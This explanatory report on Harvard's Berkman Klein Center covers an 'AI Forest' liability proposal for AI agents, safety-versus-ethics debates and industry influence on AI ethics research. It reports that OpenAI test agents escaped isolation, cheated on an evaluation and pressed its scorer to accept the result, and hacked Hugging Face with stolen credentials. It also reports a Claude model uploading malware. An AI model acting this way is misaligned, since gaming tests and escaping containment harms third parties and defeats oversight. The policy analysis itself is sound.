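In December 2026 Seán Boddy and coauthors posted "Charter of the AI Forest," which turns the canine framework into a legal proposal. The paper is due to appear in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Boddy is on the center's staff and helped with the research for its February 2026 workshop on agents, according to the center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026).

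The title refers to the Charter of the Forest of 1217, which regulated England's royal hunting grounds. Among other things, it provided for cutting three claws from a dog's forefoot so that the dog couldn't chase the king's deer, and set a fine of three shillings for owners who didn't comply. Boddy and coauthors take from this period the idea of sorting animals by danger and domesticity, with a different remedy for each group. Their proposal, which Solum (2026) summarizes in *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, has four steps:

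1. An agent with a known principal, the person or organization it acts for, wears a "digital collar." This identifies the principal and describes what the agent can do.
2. An agent with no identifiable principal can incorporate, which gives it a legal identity of its own.
3. To use the open network, an incorporated agent must have assets or insurance that can pay for harm it causes.
4. Because the network restricts other agents, wild agents may choose to incorporate. The authors call this "self-domestication."

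Weinstock has described how the collar might work. A bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't identify an owner, while a shop might let such an agent browse but not buy. The purpose of incorporating an agent is to give an injured person someone to sue and some money to collect. Companies are already nonhuman bodies that can own property and appear in court.

Weinstock takes the last step from the much older story of how wolves became dogs, not from medieval law, since English rulers had hunters kill wolves. The wolves that became dogs didn't choose to. Over many generations, the tamer ones stayed near villages, got food, survived and bred. Something similar could happen with agents if registered ones earned more and people copied them more often, but that wouldn't help with the agents that stayed wild.

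### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The paper cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that a new kind of actor has arrived. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when about 1,200 of them, each supposed to be isolated, communicated through an unapproved channel. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

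About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They got in partly with stolen credentials and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection, KQED reported.

A collar, or readable identifier, would have helped most during those days, because Hugging Face could have called OpenAI at once and OpenAI could have stopped the test. But these agents were not supposed to reach the internet, so OpenAI might not have given them collars. Agents that steal credentials might also remove a collar or steal someone else's. These agents also broke in, whereas a collar check works on agents that request access normally.

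The other steps would have changed almost nothing. The agents had a principal, so they would have had no reason to incorporate, and OpenAI was worth suing without a special fund. California sued the company and its parent foundation on November 16. It seeks court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California could easily identify whom to sue, though the court hasn't decided whether OpenAI is liable.

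The case also exposes a weakness in the domesticity scale, which combines ownership with control. OpenAI owned the agents but had lost control of them. Farrar presents the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, which fits if domesticity means control. If it means having someone to sue, the agents were more like escaped pit bulls. A legal scheme needs to separate ownership from control, because a victim would want to hold an owner who loses control responsible. Animal law usually does this. In most American states, someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal must pay for the harm it does even if they took every precaution, and they usually remain responsible if it escapes.

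### Would an ownerless agent register?

AI agents would have a reason to register if they could not open a bank account or sell services without doing so. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) relies on a similar incentive in its three-tier proposal. The first tier is a simple identifier, the second adds legal protections that make registration attractive, and the third requires a surety bond, a financial guarantee that pays if the agent fails to meet its obligations.

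Wild agents may have little reason to register. A stray agent repeating an old task may have no plan that registration would help, and an agent whose goal is theft gains little from an identity that makes it easier to sue. The agents most likely to register already want to do lawful business and are probably the least dangerous. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has also asked how anyone could punish an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Cowen and Pearson examine whether requiring agents to hold capital could give them something to lose, but this deters an agent only if it considers the possible loss when it acts.

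The incentive to incorporate also depends on how well websites can keep unregistered agents out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes excluding ownerless agents instead. Its registry would refuse any agent set up to act for itself, and an agent that lost its principal would lose its access when its credential expired. Nobody would need to invite wild agents in if websites could enforce that rule everywhere, and wild agents would have no reason to incorporate if websites couldn't enforce it at all. Boddy and coauthors' scheme makes the most sense when evading the checks is possible but more burdensome than registering. The internet may well turn out that way, since most security works like this, but it is a narrower case for incorporation than the wolf story suggests.

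The scheme would also require some wild agents to have access to money, which Weinstock himself says makes an agent "much more dangerous." Insurance is the better option because the insurer would hold most of the money and could inspect the agent before covering it. At a workshop in August 2026, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and the Center for AI Safety discussed agent IDs and legal personhood, and the resulting proposals in AI Frontiers include ways to stop rogue agents from acquiring large sums.

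If the law required an agent to hold only $50,000 and the agent caused $2 million in damage, the victims would recover at most 2.5 cents on the dollar. A low requirement could also tempt people to launch a risky agent, hide their connection to it and let it incorporate as an orphan. To prevent this, the original principal would have to remain fully liable if found after the agent incorporated.

### Whether independence excuses the builders

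Critics of the "rogue AI" story worry that it draws attention away from the companies behind the AI. The law professor Kate Klonick argued this about Hugging Face in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), blaming self-serving hype for steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. When a passenger sued Air Canada over its chatbot's false statement about a refund, the airline tried to shift the blame by suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

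American courts seem to be going the same way. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in summer 2026 that when an agent enters a computer system, a person does the "accessing" under federal hacking law, though it can be hard to say which person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes extending this approach across the law by attributing an agent's conduct to identifiable human principals. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the companies behind agents liable when those agents hack other people's systems.

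Under the collar that Boddy and coauthors propose, a known principal stays responsible, and incorporation is only for agents without one. But a developer facing a large claim would have a strong incentive to argue that its agent had become a wolf, and the framework's loose definition of domesticity would make that argument easier. A rule that principals remain liable even after losing control of their agents would prevent that defense.

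*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the prior problem of identifying which AI caused the harm. An agent can copy itself, split or merge with others, and what looks like one agent may be several running on different models. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as it persists over time. The collar supplies thin identity, but incorporation needs thick identity because a court that seizes an agent's assets has to know that the copy it is dealing with belongs to the same agent. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that AI systems run but humans own, whereas Boddy and coauthors would allow an agent with no person involved.

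Many cases will have several principals, and a collar naming one responsible party can obscure this. *Acting with AI*, a June 2026 paper, is about harm that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. It draws on the rules for people who act together and divides cases by how the person and the AI interacted. This approach spreads liability over several parties. For example, a user might tell an agent to cut costs, the company running it might have switched off a confirmation step, and the developer might have ignored a known fault. If the loss was $100,000, a court could make the user liable for $10,000, the company for $40,000 and the developer for $50,000.

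This is more useful than incorporation for the cases courts have now. The Hugging Face incident was unusually simple because OpenAI both developed and used the agents. With most agents, the developer and the user are different companies, and victims need a way to divide responsibility among existing people and companies. Incorporation is better seen as a fallback for agents that have no one behind them.

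### Joseph's research on agency

Joseph is the Berkman Klein Center's first chief AI scientist. He has a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from MIT, where he studied how artificial systems learn to operate in complex environments. The center appointed him to measure and guide the agency of AI systems and to develop benchmarks that go beyond "intelligence." The February workshop raised related questions about how to limit an agent's "operational agency" and what kinds of identifier agents should carry. This work has not yet produced measurements that would show where an agent belongs on either of the framework's scales.

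In *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (Farrar, 2026), Joseph explains why he believes AI agents "may not generally remain in our (collective) control." He says that competition pushes companies to put speed ahead of safety, and that training a model is often more like steering the growth of an organism than building something well understood. He therefore thinks of self-governing agents as something like a new species that people will have to live with.

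OpenAI's record gives some support to the first part of this view. California says in its complaint that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. But a company losing control of its agents for a few days doesn't show how likely society is to lose control of them for good.

Joseph also sees limits in the animal comparison. People have moral intuitions about animals that they may not want to apply to AI. Animals also tend to do harm in single violent acts, whereas many low-risk agents might cause damage only gradually and in combination. The canine framework assesses agents one at a time, so it could rate every agent in such a group as low-risk, as it would have rated the two Amazon pricing programs.

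## The center's place between AI ethics and AI safety

Joseph's concern about losing control of AI agents puts him on the safety side of a long dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers mostly study how future systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, while ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labor. Each side often accuses the other of drawing attention and money to the wrong problem.

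The center's early community leaned toward ethics. Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research who helped start the center's working group on ethical technology, co-wrote *Ghost Work* (2019), about the low-paid people who label data and check content for systems that look automatic. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist on the center's board, used his keynote at the 2018 USENIX Security Symposium to criticize engineers for connecting machine-learning systems they didn't understand to things that matter. He blamed the mistaken belief that technology is value-neutral.

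Mickens has since taken up a safety problem as well. According to the center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026), he is working with a new fellow, Sam Suri, on "sandboxing" misaligned models, or running them where they can do little damage.

### The AI Triad

The Berkman Klein Center now sorts the debate into three camps, which it calls the *AI Triad*. Accelerationists see AI as a source of progress and economic growth, while safetyists warn of existential risks that people may be unable to control. Skeptics reject stories of both salvation and doom, and look at how AI worsens existing inequalities. Most people in AI ethics would count as skeptics.

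On November 5, 2025, Zittrain moderated a debate with one speaker from each camp. The fullest account is *AI Triad*, a student-written article on almamater.at. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote technological progress, spoke for the accelerationists. He suggested that AI might do for mental labor what engines did for physical labor, and that the economy could then grow by 20% a year. At that rate, it would double in less than four years.

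Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, agreed with much of this but wanted precautions first. He thought AI might automate cognitive labor within five to ten years, and he argued that even a 10% chance of catastrophe justified caution, as it would for someone about to board a plane. He asked for more openness from the leading developers, outside audits and tests before release. He didn't want heavy regulation yet, but he thought the government might have to moderate the race between companies.

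Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, objected to the word "transformational" because it hides assumptions. She argued that the industry has come to measure progress by scale, which only a few giant companies can afford, and that depending on so few suppliers is bad for markets, democracy and national security. Letting people adjust a model for themselves would not solve this, she said, because access doesn't ensure that they share in the value. She wanted researchers to revisit choices made since 2012, when the success of the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the current AI boom.

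McGrail and Kak agreed that concentrated power was a major threat, and McGrail suggested using antitrust law against some of OpenAI's deals. But McGrail feared that one company could dominate through superintelligent AI, while Kak was describing companies that are already too powerful. This difference could divide them over remedies. Kak asked whether some interventions might accidentally strengthen the largest companies, and expensive audits could do that if small developers couldn't afford them. The students' account doesn't record Crawford taking a position on this.

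The center also lists a Harvard course, built on the Triad, about the law and corporate governance of the most advanced AI models. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, students hear from guests from each camp and compare the assumptions behind their views. The eight speakers in the accompanying series include Gabriel Weil, who argues for using tort law against catastrophic AI risk, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Tim Hwang, the Initiative's former director. None of the eight is known mainly for research on bias or labor, so the skeptics get less space in the series than their place in the Triad would suggest.

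### A translation guide for the three camps

Jeffrey Snover, a retired engineer who invented Microsoft's PowerShell software, began a fellowship at the center in March 2026 to build what he calls the AI Triad Rosetta Stone. Snover thinks the policy debate is failing because the camps use words such as "risk," "harm" and "safety" to mean different things, and so can't tell what they disagree about. He traces conflicts to people's goals and incentives, their beliefs about the facts, and their methods of analyzing data.

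Suppose two people disagree about whether a hospital should use an AI system to rank emergency patients. If one thinks the system misses 10% of urgent cases and the other thinks it misses 2%, a test could settle the disagreement. If they agree on 5% but one objects that most of the missed patients are poor, another accuracy test won't settle it, because they disagree about what the hospital should value.

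Snover planned to survey existing frameworks, combine them into one, test the result in workshops and publish a toolkit for policymakers, journalists and engineers. He also hoped to build a program that colors passages of a document by how much the camps agree with them.

The project would help most where people misunderstand each other, and less where a company understands its critics but would lose money by agreeing with them. When a reader of his blog objected that politicians and "oligarchs" care about votes and money, Snover joked that he may have overestimated how many people want to understand others. Kak's objection to "transformational" points to another difficulty, which is that a shared vocabulary can favor one camp before the discussion begins.

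### Whether three camps are enough

The field is better described as three camps than two, because the split between ethics and safety leaves out people who think the main danger is moving too slowly. The debate also showed that Crawford and McGrail, who come from opposing camps, expect similar things from the technology but differ over how much risk to accept on the way.

The weakest category is "skeptic," which combines two separate opinions. The center's course page defines skeptics as people who doubt that AI will be transformative, while its page for the debate stresses their concern about inequality. But an economist might expect AI to replace most office workers within ten years and, for that reason, consider inequality the greatest danger. It would be clearer to ask people separately how capable they expect AI to become and which harms they consider most urgent.

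The scheme also leaves out people who care mainly about something else, such as military advantage or whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Several of the center's fellows are hard to place in it. Sabriya Alam studies how American Muslims use AI for religious guidance, and Joshua Tan wants governments and communities to build AI as public infrastructure. Nor does the Triad have an obvious place for the concerns of poorer countries, which the center had tried to bring into the debate at its 2017 symposium in Rio.

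Zittrain seems to treat the categories as open to revision. He invited the audience to improve the terms, and when he asked people to hum for the camp they favored, some were uncertain or hummed for more than one. The Triad works well enough for choosing speakers who will disagree, but it is less reliable for describing what a particular person believes.

### Fellows and affiliates who disagree

Stephen Casper, who joined as a fellow in March 2026, works on technical safeguards and how governments can use them. *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026* gives his topic as the technical challenges facing new AI governance institutions. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which he co-wrote before the fellowship, researchers removed material related to biological weapons from the training data for a set of language models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further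 training meant to restore the dangerous knowledge.

This matters most for open models, which anyone can download and retrain, because safeguards added after the main training are usually easy to remove. Casper and his coauthors acknowledge that the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and faculty associate of the center, and Sayash Kapoor, an affiliate, doubt that AI calls for extraordinary government intervention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. Narayanan presented the argument at the center in April 2025. According to Harvard Law School's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he distinguishes between AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications.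 A method can improve in months while hospitals and courts take years to change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting who may have powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They also object to treating AI as a separate species, an approach close to the one that Joseph, the center's chief AI scientist, recommends.

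Their forecast is about how quickly society changes, so fast progress in capabilities since 2025 doesn't refute it. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with their view. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan says that an AI system's power also depends on its environment, which "is something that we control." OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them. The incident shows that a leading company failed to exercise that control, but better isolation might have stopped the agents, so it doesn't show that control is impossible.

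Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, are center affiliates who write together about AI and democracy. In their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, so it could help citizens and legislators or help those who already dominate them. They want publicly developed AI as an alternative to corporate systems. In July 2026 they wrote in *The Guardian* that the fight against AI data centers was important. According to the center's summary, they also argued that it had overshadowed broader questions.

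Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He supports a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. He says that if companies could blame faulty software, they would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with systems that also relieve them of liability. His rule covers most of the cases courts face now, but it offers little help when nobody can find the deployer.

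### Pascal's view of catastrophic risk

Pascal, the center's executive director, gave his own view in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* in August 2026. He said that catastrophic risk "warrants serious attention" but that policymakers give disproportionate attention to it and to the most advanced models. He wants more focus on the areas where most people will encounter AI, such as health care, finance, work and education. He also thinks governments should reject the claim that superhuman AI is inevitable.

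Pascal gave no measure of how policymakers divide their attention. The EU offers some support for his view, since its rules for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while the main duties for systems used in hiring and credit are still on hold. American states are a counterexample, and he praised them for being active on the AI that affects daily life.

Pascal shares some of the safety camp's concerns. He said he was worried about truly autonomous agents and hoped the Hugging Face incident would be a "wake-up call." But the center's 15 new fellows for 2026–27 fit his preference for focusing on AI's everyday effects. Only Suri has a project mainly about containing misaligned models, and most of the others study how AI affects people's relationships, work, faith or politics.

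### Anthropic and Microsoft at the center

The center held two panels with AI company staff in September 2026. The first, on September 14, paired Jackson Kernion, who leads Anthropic's human feedback program, with Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft. More than 100 people came, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Archer put the probability of artificial general intelligence at zero and compared those who forecast it to physicists of the 1700s who thought their field was nearly finished.

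Kernion saw less of a gap between people and machines. *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) reported his view that the human mind was no different in kind from a monkey's, and that what language models lack is continuous experience, since each conversation starts afresh. He worried more about people misusing AI than about runaway systems. He called the recent break-ins by agents "clear failures of alignment," but said that monitoring could have caught them and "just wasn't happening."

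The second panel, on September 17, was about the constitution Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. The document describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, conceded that Claude doesn't always follow it. *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Larkin, 2026) describes a case in which a Claude model, Mythos 5, mistook the real internet for a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library. Someone caught the malware within an hour.

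Larkin also compares the constitution with a code of conduct that Microsoft published the same week. Microsoft rejects legal personhood for AI, while Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. Microsoft's position seems to rule out the incorporated agents that Boddy and coauthors propose.

Kingsland's admission was useful because it came from Anthropic, but the company had already published the Mythos 5 case. The audience at a panel like this can question a company about what it has disclosed but can do little to uncover anything else.

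### The charge that academic AI ethics served industry

People at the center criticized corporate influence on AI research while the Initiative was still running. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who was then one of the center's directors, warned in *Nature* that technology companies were trying to bend research and regulation in their favor (Benkler 2019, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*). His examples included Amazon's partnership with the US National Science Foundation on fairness research and Facebook's $7.5 million for an AI ethics center in Munich.

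Benkler accepted that companies should contribute, but in passages quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he said they couldn't keep the power to frame research on their own systems. He wanted public funding and peer review for organizations that work on fair AI, and wanted governments to insist that companies share data. The Initiative didn't meet his standard because its money came from private donors. Hoffman, one of the two largest donors, sat on Microsoft's board.

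That December, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group at the Media Lab, made a much harsher charge in The Intercept. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits. Governments could leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require modest technical fixes, or restrict a technology outright. Ochigame wrote that companies could accept the first two and that most of the well-funded work on AI ethics supported one or the other. With facial recognition, for instance, Microsoft backed rules requiring bias tests, while several cities banned government use.

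The article's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of risk scores before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such scores and thought the draft treated the scores as a technical problem that better data could fix. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. He stayed, although he complained in an email that its members "water down stuff we try to say."

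That email supports the charge against the Partnership, but it also shows that Ito's group was arguing for tighter limits than the companies wanted. The Initiative's own output is also mixed. It paid for *Interventions over Predictions*, which attacked the purpose of court risk scores, and gave early money to The Markup, which investigates technology companies. Donors who wanted to protect the industry from criticism would have been unlikely to fund either.

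Other evidence favors Ochigame. Hwang led Google's global public policy on AI before directing the Initiative, and companies announcing their own ethics programs cited research the Initiative had supported. The Initiative's stated aim, quoted in the evaluation published by the Knight Foundation (2022), was to ensure that people develop and deploy AI in line with fairness, autonomy and justice. Research on how to deploy a system well fits that aim better than research on whether to deploy it at all.

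Academic critics made a similar argument without relying on the Media Lab's emails. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) studied prominent statements of AI values and found that the statements borrowed critics' language while narrowing the range of alternatives. This evidence concerns public statements and doesn't show that donors influenced research at Harvard.

Ito did not respond to The Intercept, and Microsoft declined to comment. The main responses came from scholars who defended ethics as a subject. In a 2020 paper, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, then at Harvard, agreed that companies misuse ethical language but warned against "ethics bashing," which treats all moral philosophy as a cover for business. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) adds that criticizing AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values AI reflects.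 These are good reasons to keep studying ethics, but they don't address the charge about who paid for the research and how companies used it.

Ochigame conceded that some of the research was "useful and nuanced" and that individuals could be sincere. Ochigame gave no count to support the article's claim about "the majority" of well-funded work. The case that companies used academic ethics to argue for mild regulation is strong, but the case that the center's researchers wrote what companies wanted is weaker.

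### Ties to the Partnership on AI, AI Now and Data & Society

Ochigame's account of the Partnership is about the Media Lab, which was a member, and gives no example of the center shaping the Partnership's advice. The center was connected to the Media Lab through the Initiative, since Ito helped oversee the fund that paid for work at both institutions. The center and the Media Lab also worked together on risk scores, including on the 2017 letter to Massachusetts lawmakers.

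The article also listed AI Now and the Data & Society Research Institute among organizations with industry money. A Microsoft researcher co-founded AI Now, which took some funding from Microsoft and Google. Another Microsoft researcher, danah boyd, founded Data & Society with an initial grant from the company. The center is connected to both organizations mainly through individuals. Boyd was a longtime fellow of the center, and Moira Weigel, the faculty associate who hosted the panel with Kernion and Archer, once held a fellowship at Data & Society. Kak argued at the center in 2025 that AI companies have too much power, so AI Now's early funding evidently didn't lead it to defend the industry.

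### The comments on Claude's constitution

Zittrain, Joseph and Weinstock have also advised Anthropic directly. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette that the three gave "detailed feedback" on Claude's constitution as external commenters. According to Larkin, more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges external reviewers without naming them.

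It is unclear whether Anthropic paid the three reviewers or asked them to keep anything confidential, what they recommended, and whether the company changed the text as a result. The center says it has no corporate funding, but that wouldn't rule out a fee paid directly to a reviewer.

Anthropic chose the reviewers and decided which comments to accept, which is the kind of control over moral evaluation that Benkler objected to. Still, advising a company is different from letting it write the law, and the outside lawyers may well have improved the document. Zittrain then moderated the September panel on the document he had reviewed, and Weinstock was a panelist. The Harvard Gazette reported both men's roles. If the three reviewers published their comments, readers could compare them with the final text and judge how much the reviewers influenced it.
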